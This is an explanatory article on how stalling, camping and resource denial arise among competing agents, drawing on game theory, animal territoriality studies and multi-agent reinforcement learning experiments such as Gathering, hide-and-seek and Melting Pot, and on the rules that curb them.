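# Stalling and resource denial among competing agents: how they arise and which rules stop them

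## What counts as stalling and resource denial?

A player stalls when it prolongs a contest without trying to decide it, because it gains more from delay than from action. A player engages in resource denial when it keeps a rival from a resource, whether or not it has any use for the resource itself. Both are old problems in sport and video games, where rule-makers have responded with clocks, penalties and changes to the playing field. In the past decade, researchers have also seen both behaviors emerge in computer programs that learn to compete by trial and error. Research on the subject draws on game theory, which studies each player's best choice given what the others do, and on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn at once from the rewards their actions bring.

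Most of the problem shows up in a small game where two players share a field with one apple tree. The tree bears an apple every five steps, and whoever picks it gets one point. Each player has a beam that puts the other out of the game for 25 steps. One player never leaves the tree, picks every apple as it ripens, and fires whenever the other comes within range. The other player circles at a distance and scores nothing.

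This is a simplified version of Gathering, a game that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* to study conflict over scarce food. The original game has several apples, each of which grows back after a fixed delay, and two hits of the beam remove a player.

### The vocabulary, applied to the tree

Each of the two players is an agent, meaning a human or program that chooses actions to raise its own payoff. The reward is the number an agent receives after each step, here 1 for an apple and 0 for anything else. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes, such as "fire if the rival is in line, otherwise pick an apple." Guarding is a property of a policy and can't be identified from a single action, since one shot of the beam might be an accident or a one-off. Leibo and colleagues likewise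 treat cooperation and defection as properties of policies.

Agents usually discount later rewards, multiplying the value of a reward *t* steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. This factor can determine whether the guard gains by firing. Suppose the two players would otherwise split the crop evenly, and the guard must give up one ripe apple to aim. Removing the rival for 25 steps brings the guard five apples instead of an expected two and a half. With γ at 0.99, the default in Gathering, the extra two and a half apples are worth about 2.16 at the moment of firing, well above the one given up. With γ at 0.8, they are worth about 0.24, and the guard would do better to keep picking. Consistent with this, Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor used the beam more readily, except where apples grew back too fast for one agent to eat them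 all.

The tree and its two players form a Markov game, which is played in steps. At each step, the current state (where each player stands, whether an apple is ripe, how long a removed player must still sit out) and all the players' actions determine the rewards and the probability of each possible next state. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea to Shapley, who called these games stochastic games in 1953, and to Littman, who wrote about them in 1994. In most games in this literature, an agent sees only part of the state. A Gathering player sees 15 squares ahead, so a guard may have to respond to a rival it hasn't seen for some time.

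An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Suppose the guard stays at the tree and fires whenever the rival approaches, and the rival comes only when nobody is there. Neither gains by changing its policy alone, because the rival would be shot if it approached and the guard would lose the apples to the rival if it left. This is therefore an equilibrium, and the rival gets nothing for as long as the game lasts. Whether it is still an equilibrium in a richer game depends on factors such as how long a hit agent is removed and what else the two could be doing.

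Programs often learn their policies through self-play, training against present or past copies of themselves. At the tree, one program would learn both the guard's part and the outcast's. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview of the field, self-play is proven to converge to an equilibrium only in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss and both see everything. In other games, self-play can cycle through policies without settling. Gathering is one of these other games, because its players see only part of the field and both lose out when an apple goes unpicked. Leibo and colleagues did not use self-play in Gathering. They gave each agent its own network and let it treat the other agent as part of the environment.

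### What "emergent" means

Researchers call a behaviour emergent when no reward names it and training finds it all the same. In Gathering a hit with the beam pays nothing to either player, and the only reason to fire is competition over the apples. Agents come upon that reason by accident. They act at random when training begins, so the beam sometimes strikes home. The learning algorithm keeps an estimate, usually written *Q*, of the total reward that will follow from each action in each situation. After every step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards

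r + γ · max *Q*(next situation, next action),

that is, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. For a successful shot *r* is zero. The situation that follows, however, has no rival in it, and once the algorithm has learned that such situations yield more apples, their higher value passes back to the shot. Repeated over millions of steps, this turns a stray shot into a habit.

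A behaviour can be emergent even if researchers were looking for it. Leibo and colleagues, for example, varied the supply of apples to see whether conflict would appear. The word also doesn't imply that the agent planned to harm anyone, since the algorithm above contains no term for the rival's losses.

### Four behaviours that look alike

An observer can find it hard to tell a player who sits still from one who keeps others away, and the players' own terms don't help much. Four cases need separate names because the rules that stop one may not stop another.

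An agent can deny a resource to others by guarding it for its own use. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a game with twelve agents and patches of apples that grow back faster the more apples remain nearby. Only one agent had a working beam, and it learned to keep the other eleven out of a territory. It ranged over less ground than they did and collected more. It also harvested slowly enough for its patch to recover, which made sense only because nobody else could get in. This kind of guarding requires a way to turn others back and a resource that one agent can hold, which in practice means a compact patch with few ways in. Agents can also deny a resource by removing their rivals, without guarding a fixed place. In a gathering game described in *MAgent* (2017), a platform for simulating very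 large numbers of agents, the trained agents rush to the food first and try to kill each other when two come close.

A stranger case is denying opponents a resource one does not use, and the best-known example comes from hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams by self-play in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored 1 for each step in which all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise; seekers scored the reverse. Neither team was rewarded for touching objects. Hiders learned to build forts from boxes, and seekers learned to climb in by ramp. The hiders then learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers could move. They did not need the ramps for their fort and locked them only to keep the seekers from using them. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent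 Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023), hiders likewise pulled the ramp into their room, or pushed it far from the wall, and locked it.

Denial also requires a resource that a player can hold. Here, the hiders held objects by locking them. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it, so no hider had to stand guard, and a penalty on loitering would not have affected this behaviour.

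Camping is waiting at a place where a prize or a rival is expected to appear. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Capture the Flag, a game won by the team that captures the other's flag more times in five minutes. Some of the agents learned to wait inside the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, a tactic human players also use. Among the versions tested, only agents whose networks worked on both a fast and a slow timescale showed this behavior. The camper does not hold the flag while it waits, but the flag must return to a predictable place. The same agents also learned to defend their own base, which is guarding.

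Agents can end up waiting for each other even when no resource is involved. Two fencers may stand out of reach of each other because whoever attacks first exposes a target. The technical regulations of the international fencing federation (FIE, 2025) define "unwillingness to fight" as one minute of fencing without a hit, and even an off-target hit restarts the minute. From the 2026–27 season, the referee gives both fencers a penalty card the first time this happens, and each card counts as a hit against its holder. Remedies such as breaking up territory or taxing hoards don't apply here. Each fencer waits because the other does, so a remedy has to make attacking more attractive or waiting less so.

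A single policy can fit more than one category. An apple in Gathering grows back where it stood, so a player standing guard between two apples is also camping. One frame from Leibo and colleagues shows a player aiming its beam at the spot where the apples return.

### Telling stalling from sound defence

SmashWiki's entry *Stalling*, about the fighting-game series Super Smash Bros., defines stalling as a deliberate attempt to avoid conflict and waste time, either to make the game unplayable or to win when time runs out. It distinguishes this from what fighting-game players call camping, where a player keeps their distance but still means to fight.

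That definition depends on intention, which a referee can only guess at and a trained program may not have. A more workable test is whether the behaviour moves the contest towards a decision. Some tournament rules already use a similar test. According to SmashWiki, many events for the game *Melee* allow a player up to 60 attempts at "planking", or repeatedly hanging from the edge of the stage to stay out of reach, and apply the limit only if the match runs out of time. Supernova, a 2025 tournament, treated more than five uses of the same special move away from the stage as stalling, but exempted players who were plainly trying to get back or to engage the opponent.

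The test is awkward to apply to a player who has a lead and runs away until time expires. Each second of running does bring the match nearer its end, and so, in a sense, nearer a decision, but only because the match is timed. Without a clock, the fleeing player would never win, whereas a defender who blocks an attack and strikes back eventually would. Basketball teams that used to pass the ball around to protect a lead fail the test for the same reason.

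This definition distinguishes between the earlier examples, which could all be called "passive". Hiders who lock away a ramp are not stalling, because their game lasts a fixed 240 steps, each step after the opening phase is scored, and they win by staying hidden. The guard at the tree is denying a resource, but it scores with every apple and gains nothing from delay itself. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a clearer case of stalling, although each move looked like an attack. An agent for the board game Stratego kept moving one piece back and forth between two squares to threaten a weaker enemy piece, which the rules permit up to a limit. As a result, it drew some games against people that it could have won.

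Any measurable version of the test will misjudge someone. The fencing rule doesn't require the referee to judge intent, but it also penalizes a fencer who spends a minute patiently drawing the opponent into a mistake, and it punishes both fencers even when one of them wanted to fight. SmashWiki describes the opposite problem with looser rules, where players disagree about when stalling becomes "excessive" and some consider it a skilled and legitimate way to win.

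### Who bears the cost

SmashWiki reports that most spectators find stalling boring and most players find it annoying, and long matches delay the tournament for everyone else. The Stratego agent's repeated threats also irritated its human opponents, so its developers restricted those threats.

Perolat and colleagues compared maps that differed in how easily an agent could close off part of the apple supply, and found more inequality between agents where exclusion was possible. An agent excluded during training loses experience as well as apples, because it gets little practice at harvesting.

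For a designer, stalling is a problem because it limits what agents learn. Jaderberg and colleagues matched agents of similar skill so that the result of each training game would be uncertain enough to teach them something. But two cautious policies that always draw learn very little, however evenly matched they are. Resource denial is less clearly harmful to learning. When the hiders in Baker and colleagues' experiment learned to lock the ramps, the researchers expected no further strategies to emerge. Roughly a quarter of a billion games later, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the hiders' fort. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes too.

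## When is it rational to guard or wait for ever?

An agent that guards a tree or refuses to attack may be doing the best it can, given what its rival is doing. Several small models from biology and game theory show when this is so. The models differ mainly in what happens to a lone aggressor, which usually loses in some models and takes the prize unopposed in others.

### The waiting game

Suppose two equally skilled sides must each choose to attack or wait without seeing the other's choice. A win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1. If both attack, each is equally likely to win, so the expected value for each is 0. If only one attacks, it wins with probability *p*, which is below one half because attacking leaves it exposed. If both wait, they draw, which is worth *d* to each.

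A lone attacker can therefore expect *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is negative. Writing *a* = 1 − 2*p* for the defender's edge, the attacker expects −*a* and the defender *a*. The payoffs to one side are:

| | The other side attacks | The other side waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 0 | −*a* |
| **Wait** | *a* | *d* |

Against an attacker, waiting pays *a* and attacking pays 0, so waiting is better whenever the defender has any edge at all. Against a side that waits, waiting pays *d* and attacking pays −*a*, so waiting is better if

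*d* > −*a*.

When this condition holds, waiting is the best choice whatever the other side does, and the only equilibrium is for both to wait.

If *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 0, the defender's edge is 0.4. An agent gets 0.4 by waiting and 0 by attacking if its rival attacks, and 0 by waiting and −0.4 by attacking if its rival waits, so waiting is better by 0.4 in both cases. Even an agent that knew its rival would never attack would do better to wait, because its own attack would fail seven times in ten.

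Attacking a side that waits is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than (1 + *d*)/2. If a draw is worth nothing, the attacker needs a better than even chance of winning. If each side values a draw at 0.2, the attacker needs a better than 60% chance. A negative draw value lowers this threshold, but waiting remains the best choice until *d* falls below −*a*. Beyond that point, there is a mixed equilibrium in which each side attacks some of the time.

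When *d* is zero, the players lose nothing by stalling. Each expects 0 whether both wait or both attack, so neither has a reason to want the deadlock broken, although spectators or designers might.

Each side in this game chooses only once, but in most real contests an agent can choose again at every step. Repetition alone doesn't give an agent a reason to attack. If an attack is worth −*a* both now and later, an agent that discounts the future prefers attacking later to attacking now, and prefers never attacking to either. A more serious omission is that *p* is fixed. A good fencer uses the waiting time to draw the opponent out of position, and attacks once the chance of success is above one half. The game also has no penalty for waiting and no prize that either side can use in the meantime.

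### When a resource is worth guarding

A guard collects while it waits, so it has a different calculation to make. Brown (1964), in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, asked why some birds defend large feeding territories and others defend little more than a nest. Brown's answer was that animals compete for whatever is in short supply, but fight over it only where it is "economically defendable". The food, mates or nesting space that a bird gains by aggression must outweigh the time, energy and opportunities it loses and the injuries it risks. For a single agent, the idea comes down to guarding when

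exclusive yield − cost of defence > yield from sharing or leaving.

The apple tree described earlier yields 0.2 apples per step. If each rival walks back into range as soon as its 25 steps out of the game are over, and the guard loses one ripe apple with each shot, a single rival reduces the guard's harvest by 0.04 apples per step. The guard still gets 0.16 apples per step, compared with 0.1 from an even split, so guarding is the better choice.

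Guarding the tree is better than sharing it only when there are fewer than four rivals. Each additional rival reduces what the guard keeps by 0.04, but also reduces the share it could expect if it stopped guarding. With three rivals, the guard keeps 0.08 and would get 0.05 by sharing. With four, both figures are 0.04. With five, shooting leaves the guard with no apples, whereas sharing would give it a sixth of the crop, or 0.033.

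Guarding can also be pointless when food is plentiful, since an agent loses little by sharing what it could not have eaten. *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975* (Reflections on Papers Past, 2020) recounts how Frank Gill and Larry Wolf found this in golden-winged sunbirds in the mountains of Kenya. Holding a territory was a net benefit when nectar was scarce but a net loss when it was abundant. Similarly, where apples were plentiful, more patient Gathering agents were no readier to fire than less patient ones.

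Brown gives examples of two reasons for leaving food undefended. Brandt's cormorant feeds only at sea, where defending a feeding area would be impractical if not impossible, and defends only its nest and a few feet of bare ground around it. A male sage grouse might be able to defend food for its young, but food is not scarce in the breeding season and a conspicuous male near the nest would attract predators. Males instead fight over small display grounds where females come to mate. In the study Brown drew on, the dominant males had 74% of 174 observed matings.

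Brown also described a case close to pure denial. During outbreaks of the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that some warblers eat, there is more than enough food for every bird. Aggression can still spread through the population, because the birds that a territory owner shuts out do not breed. In natural selection, as in a zero-sum game, success is relative to others. If two players at the apple tree are competing for the larger total, an even split is worth nothing to either. The guard would then give up anything less than 0.2 apples per step to defend the tree, twice the limit when it cares only about its own apples.

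The inequality treats the number of intruders as fixed, but intruders may respond to how fiercely an owner defends. *Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017) models a population in which some owners defend more readily than others and would-be thieves can find out which. Thieves that avoid the fierce owners do better, so caution spreads, which makes fierceness more rewarding. In the model, this feedback could sustain ownership even when defence did little or nothing to stop a theft in progress. A guard that seems to lose more by defending than it saves may therefore still benefit, because its defence deters other intruders.

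### The war of attrition

Two agents may both find the same place worth guarding, and the inequality doesn't determine which gets it. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, analysed contests in which the rivals never touch and the one that stays longer wins. Both value the prize at *V*, and each loses *k* for every step the contest lasts, whether or not it wins.

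No fixed staying time can be an equilibrium. Suppose *V* is 10, *k* is 1, and everyone stays for four steps, with chance deciding who leaves first. Each agent wins half the time and loses 4 by waiting, for an average payoff of 1. An agent that stayed slightly longer would win every time and average about 6. Others would then have to stay longer still, but once everyone stays more than five steps, the average payoff is negative, and an agent does better by leaving immediately and getting 0.

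Agents must therefore be unpredictable, and an agent will leave the matter to chance only if quitting now and holding on a moment longer are equally good. Suppose the rival quits at a rate λ. Over a short interval δ, holding on costs *k*δ and brings a chance λδ of winning *V*. The two balance when λ*V* = *k*, so

λ = *k*/*V*.

Each side quits at this rate, and the contest ends as soon as either does. The combined rate is 2*k*/*V*, so the contest lasts *V*/(2*k*) steps on average.

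For a prize of 10, the contest lasts 5 steps on average at a holding cost of 1, and 50 steps at a holding cost of 0.1. As *k* approaches zero the average grows without limit, and at zero neither side ever has a reason to leave. Individual contests vary widely around the average. The chance that one is still going after *t* steps is e^(−2*kt*/*V*), so at a holding cost of 0.1 about one contest in seven lasts more than 100 steps. (These formulas treat time as continuous, which is a good approximation when *k* is small compared with *V*.)

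Each side loses *k* per step, and the contest lasts an average of *V*/(2*k*) steps, so each side loses *V*/2 on average, whatever the value of *k*. Together these losses equal the full value of the prize, and neither side gains anything on average. A rule that raises *k* would therefore make these contests shorter but no less wasteful.

Maynard Smith warned that *V* is how much more the winner gets than the loser, not the full value of the prize. If two birds want a territory that is too small for both, the loser can settle somewhere worse, so *V* is the difference in value between the two territories. The cost of holding out includes the delay in starting to breed. An agent with a good alternative nearby therefore has less to gain by waiting and more to lose.

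By contrast, a program that has no per-step penalty and nothing else to do loses nothing by waiting. Discounting doesn't give it a reason to leave, because discounting shrinks the value of a later prize but never makes it negative, and the program gets nothing if it leaves.

An agent is also at a disadvantage if it reveals how long it intends to stay. If it truthfully shows that it will leave before its costs reach *V*, its rival can outlast it. Maynard Smith therefore predicted that animals would display at a constant intensity until they gave up, and that the length of contests would vary greatly. An earlier study of Siamese fighting fish agreed fairly well with both predictions. Contests varied greatly in length, and eventual winners and losers behaved alike until near the end.

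The better evidence comes from dung flies. Males wait at cow pats for females. Fewer females arrive as a pat goes stale, and a male that leaves early can look for a fresher one. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) reports that the males' staying times followed the predicted distribution, and that males that left early mated about as often as those that left late. But this contest involves many males, and the pat a male leaves is losing value, so the result supports the general reasoning more than the two-player formula.

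The basic model assumes that both sides value the prize equally and know it. In *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, Nalebuff and Riley (1985) assume instead that each contestant knows only its own valuation. In one equilibrium, both sides use the same strategy, and contestants who value the prize more stay longer. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each unit of time spent waiting lowers a contestant's payoff by 1, a contestant with valuation *v* leaves at time −*v* − ln(1 − *v*). This is about 0.19 when *v* is 0.5 and 1.40 when *v* is 0.9.

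Nalebuff and Riley also found a continuous range of unequal equilibria. If the contestants belong to two visibly different groups, one group can be aggressive and the other passive, even when the difference, such as a bird's colour, has no bearing on the contest. In the more extreme equilibria, the aggressive group almost always wins, although members of the passive group that value the prize very highly occasionally mount a serious challenge.

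At the end of this range, one group would stay for ever and the other would always leave at once. This is technically an equilibrium, but a fragile one. Against opponents who leave at once, an agent that would give up after a few steps does as well as one that never would, so nothing keeps agents willing to stay for ever. The threat to stay for ever is also hard to believe, because an agent would lose by carrying it out if its opponent also stayed.

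A few contestants who really never give in would remove the inequality between the two sides. Nalebuff and Riley showed that if any opponent might be one of them, only one equilibrium remains, and it treats both sides alike when their valuations come from the same distribution.

All these versions leave out fighting. They also assume that nobody uses the prize until the contest ends, which doesn't describe a guard that eats apples while its rival circles. Maynard Smith set aside what animals learn from earlier contests with the same opponent, but that learning matters a good deal for agents that meet thousands of times in training.

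### Conventions that favour the owner

The Hawk-Dove game is the standard model of contests in which contestants can injure each other. In Maynard Smith and Parker's version, a Hawk fights until it wins or is hurt, and a Dove displays but retreats if its opponent fights. The prize is worth *V*, and an injury reduces a contestant's payoff by *C*. Two Hawks each expect (*V* − *C*)/2, since one wins and the other is injured. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets *V* and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves each expect *V*/2.

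Both sides hold back in the waiting game because a lone attacker usually loses, whereas a lone aggressor in Hawk-Dove takes the whole prize. The best response to a Dove is to fight, and the best response to a Hawk is to retreat, as long as the harm from injury outweighs the value of the prize. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) lists three resulting equilibria. In two of them the players take opposite roles, and in the third, which is wasteful, both choose at random with the same odds.

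If *V* is 10 and *C* is 25, each player in the random equilibrium fights with probability *V*/*C*, or 0.4. Serious fights occur in 16% of meetings, and each player has an expected payoff of 3. Two Doves would each expect 5, but a Dove's opponent can always do better by fighting.

Players can avoid this waste if they can tell who got there first. Suppose that owners always fight and intruders always retreat. An agent that is the owner half the time expects a payoff of 5, and no one is injured. An intruder that fought an owner would expect −7.5 instead of 0, and an owner that merely displayed would expect 5 instead of 10, so neither gains by deviating. Biologists call this rule the "bourgeois" strategy. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that it can be stable even if arriving first doesn't make an agent stronger or the prize more valuable to it.

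A similar convention can settle a war of attrition. The owner is prepared to stay until its costs exceed *V*, and the intruder leaves at once. Each agent then averages *V*/2 per contest over many contests, compared with zero in the random equilibrium. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, pointed out that such a rule holds only if the fight the owner is prepared to have would do enough damage. The rule can therefore depend on the threat of a fight even when no fights are observed.

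The reverse rule, under which owners give way to intruders, is just as stable in the basic Hawk-Dove game. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* notes that this "anti-bourgeois" behaviour almost never occurs in nature, and that the game can't explain why without some added difference between owners and intruders, such as owners valuing the property more. Maynard Smith and Parker's explanation relies on such a difference. When one side has more to gain, a population that starts out ignoring the difference can evolve to let that side win, but cannot evolve the opposite rule.

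A designer can't count on learning agents to come to respect ownership by themselves. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018), agents learned by reinforcement how to behave and whom to interact with, so they could avoid aggressive neighbours. They tended strongly towards the rule that the visitor wins. They settled on the owner's rule, in which the host wins, only when fighting was worth much more to the host than to the visitor.

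#### Do owners win because they own?

Maynard Smith and Parker described two experiments suggesting that ownership settles contests. Male swallowtail butterflies in California occupy hilltops where females come to mate, and a newcomer normally retreats when the resident challenges it. A researcher let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, then released both on the same day. They fought a long and damaging contest, as one would expect if each considered itself the owner. In the other experiment, a male baboon who had watched another male form a bond with a female did not challenge him for her. When the two males swapped roles with a different female, the first arrival again kept her.

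The most famous test has held up less well. Male speckled wood butterflies perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In an early experiment, a researcher netted the owner of a patch, waited for another male to take over, and then released the original owner. The new owner won every time, as the bourgeois rule predicts. But *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) reports that in later field observations the original owner usually won the patch back. In a large cage, males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer and won more often. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners generally win because they are stronger or want the place more.

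Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, identified a weak point in the theory. The bourgeois rule is stable only if the harm from injury outweighs the value of the prize. When animals need a territory to breed, but territories last a long time and vacant ones are rare, an intruder that respects ownership will probably never breed. It therefore loses almost nothing by fighting, even if it dies. Respect for owners also makes a territory more valuable, because whoever wins it can expect to keep it. Both effects undermine the condition for stability. Grafen called this the "desperado effect" and expected owners of long-term territories to have to fight for them.

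The same thing can happen at the apple tree. The outcast scores nothing if it stays away and nothing if the beam hits it, so if the guard sometimes misses, the outcast should charge whenever it can. If there were a second tree, an outcast hit by the beam would miss the apples it could have eaten there while it was out of the game, so it would have a reason to stay away from the guard.

### Two learners that settled into unequal roles

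None of these models specifies how two agents that start out alike would come to take on different roles. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) observed this in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*. Their two agents started at the edges of a 64-by-64 grid, and each had to reach the opposite side. In one version the agents faced each other, and in the other their paths crossed at right angles. The starting positions were symmetric, so neither agent had an advantage.

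Each agent received a reward for reaching its target edge and a large penalty for hitting the other agent or leaving the grid on the wrong side. It also received a small penalty for every frame it took, which amounts to a holding cost. Both agents were deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimated the value of each action from images of the grid. They learned at the same time, each from its own rewards.

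Reddi and Vinnicombe found that one agent learned to head straight for its target, while the other learned to work around the first agent. The second agent stepped aside when they met head-on and waited for the first to pass when their paths crossed. The researchers had expected that the agents might share the burden of avoiding a collision.

The roles depended on which agent happened to find its target first. That agent shortened its route until it was a straight line. The other agent would then crash if it also went straight, so it learned to avoid the first. Once it did so reliably, the first agent would only have lost time by avoiding too.

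The payoffs are similar to those of Hawk-Dove. An agent does best by going straight while the other avoids, somewhat worse by avoiding, and by far the worst in a collision. When one agent goes straight and the other avoids, neither can do better by changing its policy alone. Reddi and Vinnicombe inferred this ranking from the rules of the game and did not report measured rewards. They also did not state how many training runs ended with these unequal roles, so the experiment shows that such roles can arise but not how often.

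These roles also differ from the bourgeois rule, under which an animal changes its behaviour depending on whether it is the owner or the intruder. Here one agent always went first and the other always gave way. The arrangement may still be more stable than the ones Grafen criticised, because the agent that gave way also reached its target, only a little later, and had a good deal to lose in a crash.

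Fixed ranks of this kind can form in larger groups too. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) showed that populations of learning agents can develop and enforce a dominance hierarchy that nobody programmed or specifically rewarded, and can pass it on to new populations. These hierarchies resemble those of chickens, mice and fish.

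## What have experiments shown about agents that shut rivals out?

With many shared resources, what users take today affects how much there will be tomorrow. A fishery, for example, recovers from light fishing but can collapse under heavy fishing. Economists call a fishery a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep anyone out and whatever one user takes is gone for the others. An agent that shuts rivals out of such a resource can change the size of the yield as well as its division, and in some experiments with learning agents, the yield has grown. Most game-theoretic models of guarding leave out this effect because they assume that the prize stays the same size whoever holds it.

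### Apples that grow back only near other apples

Perolat and colleagues studied this in their game for twelve agents, set on a large open map dotted with apples. An empty spot's chance of growing an apple at each step depends on how many apples lie within two squares: 10% for more than four, 5% for three or four, 1% for one or two, and zero for none. A patch that agents strip bare therefore stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. The researchers designed the map so that one agent could not strip it alone but several together easily could.

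As in the earlier apple tree example, each agent has a beam that removes a rival from the game for 25 steps, and firing it takes time away from picking apples. In earlier versions of the game, human players could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues preferred a sanction that worked inside the game rather than one that only changed the scores.

A rough calculation shows why sharing a patch is dangerous. Suppose one apple is left, with four empty spots around it. Each spot has a 1% chance of growing an apple, so the patch yields about 0.04 apples per step for as long as the last apple stays. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that eats each new apple as it appears values this income at about 4 apples. It should therefore leave the last apple alone. If a rival takes that apple with probability *q* in each step, the value of the patch falls to

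0.04 / (1 − 0.99(1 − *q*)).

Eating the last apple immediately is worth 1, which makes it the better choice when *q* exceeds about 3%. An agent that correctly predicts the patch will die can therefore still do best by eating the last apple before a rival does.

The experiments fit this reasoning. An agent trained alone on a small map learned a nearly optimal policy and kept its apples growing. Twelve agents training together went through three phases. In the first, which lasted roughly 900 games, they wandered about, picked the apples they came across and learned not to use the beam, which brought no benefit while apples were plentiful. In the second, they became good at finding apples, and the stock collapsed. Halfway through a typical game no apples were left, and at the low point the agents collected fewer than half as many as when they moved at random.

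The total harvest began to recover after about 1,500 games because the agents fought. Once apples were scarce, an agent could gain by removing a rival that was about to take one. The agents learned to do this first during scarcity and later when apples were more abundant. As the shooting increased, the harvest rose to slightly above its original level.

The beam helped because agents that are sitting out can't pick apples, not because any agent had learned restraint. If every agent were hit 25 steps after each return, each would spend half its time out of the game, leaving only six of the twelve harvesting at any moment. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam to check this explanation, the agents frequently exhausted the apples before the game ended.

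### One armed agent among twelve

The experiment with a single working beam, described earlier, tested whether exclusion would emerge at all. The researchers armed only one agent because an agent needs some advantage to keep eleven others out. They repeated the experiment with different random starting conditions and compared the harvests of the armed and unarmed agents.

The armed agent got higher returns partly because it kept its own territory productive, in effect harvesting there alone, and partly because the other eleven failed to hold back outside it and stripped most of the map. The gap in returns doesn't show that the twelve did better as a group than twelve unarmed agents would have, since the comparison is between members of the same group.

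### Where exclusion leads to inequality

Perolat and colleagues then gave every agent a beam and varied the walls. Three maps had the same number and arrangement of apples. In the first, each region had one entrance, in the second, each had two more, and the third had no inner walls. Another map had one entrance per region, but in one region the apples were closer together and so grew back faster.

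Returns were more unequal where regions were easier to close off. To find out whether the same agent kept winning, the researchers identified the most successful agent in the first 1,000 games and followed it through the rest of training. On the maps with extra entrances or no walls, early success brought no lasting advantage. On the plain single-entrance map, the first agent to learn exclusion did far better than the others until they caught up, but on the map with one richer region they never caught up. The pattern resembles Brown's idea of economic defendability, but here an agent must also learn to defend a place before its rivals do.

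To find out what a single agent would gain by choosing to shoot, the researchers also simulated groups that mixed trained policies that used the beam with ones that didn't. After 3,000 games of training, an agent with a shooting policy did better than one without, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve to shoot. But the group's average return was highest when five agents shot and seven did not.

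Some exclusion thus made this group richer, but further exclusion made it poorer again. No agent had a reason to stop at the better level, because each gained by starting to use the beam. Removing the beam would end the fighting but bring back the collapse, while leaving it in place would lead to more shooting than is good for the group.

These experiments compared exclusion only with open access among agents that could not negotiate, so they don't show that exclusion is the best way to preserve a resource. Perolat and colleagues point out that people manage shared resources by bargaining, building consensus and appealing to officials, none of which their agents could do. They also note that people sometimes divide a resource into territories, both in real fisheries and in similar laboratory games.

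Later work at DeepMind, where Perolat and colleagues worked, suggests that such agents have difficulty finding the gentler alternatives. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of more than 50 games for training and testing groups of agents. In one game, the apples are in rooms that a single player can defend. Agents could share a room by taking turns, which would produce just as many apples with less inequality, but the researchers had never seen agents learn this by themselves. Turn-taking would not have improved their scores either, because the main measure is the average return of the agents under test, however unevenly they divide it.

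In some tests of this game, the agents meet visitors that never fire but strip every patch they enter. The test is designed to reward agents for keeping these visitors out. Another version requires two players to defend a room, so each must rely on its partner to hold one entrance and leave enough apples on the trees.

### Territory that an attacker can destroy

An apple patch can recover if agents leave a few apples, but fighting in the Territory games does permanent damage. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced two of these games, and the 2022 version added a third.

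Players claim walls by painting them in their own colour, either touching them or flinging paint up to two squares. The paint takes 25 steps to dry. After that, each wall gives its owner a reward at a rate of 0.01 per step until someone else paints over it. In a game of 1,000 steps, a wall claimed at the start is worth about 9.75 on average.

Players also have a beam. Two hits destroy a wall, and nobody can claim it again. Two hits on a player remove it for the rest of the game and free all the walls it had claimed, whereas a hit in the apple game removes a rival for only 25 steps. A player that removed a neighbour with ten walls when 500 steps were left, and immediately repainted them all, would gain about 47 points. Shooting at walls is much less attractive because it destroys income the attacker might have taken over, but it does open a way into the neighbour's ground.

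The three games differ in how clearly the map suggests a way to divide the territory. In Territory: Open, nine players start close together, away from the walls. In Territory: Inside Out, five players start around the outside of a maze that changes every game, and they have to settle their borders as they meet. In Territory: Rooms, each player starts in its own room, and everyone could stay there. A player that breaks out to take a neighbour's room leaves its own undefended, which gives others a reason to invade. Agapiou and colleagues write that one greedy player can set off a conflict that leaves everyone worse off.

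The designers test a group by mixing its members with agents they have never encountered. In one scenario for Territory: Rooms, a single aggressive visitor joins eight agents that trained together. In another, one agent under test is placed among eight aggressors, which may attack it from any direction. Other scenarios include a visitor that does nothing. Even a passive visitor can lead to conflict, because it is easy to remove and whoever takes over its room may then have more ground than it can defend, so other players may invade.

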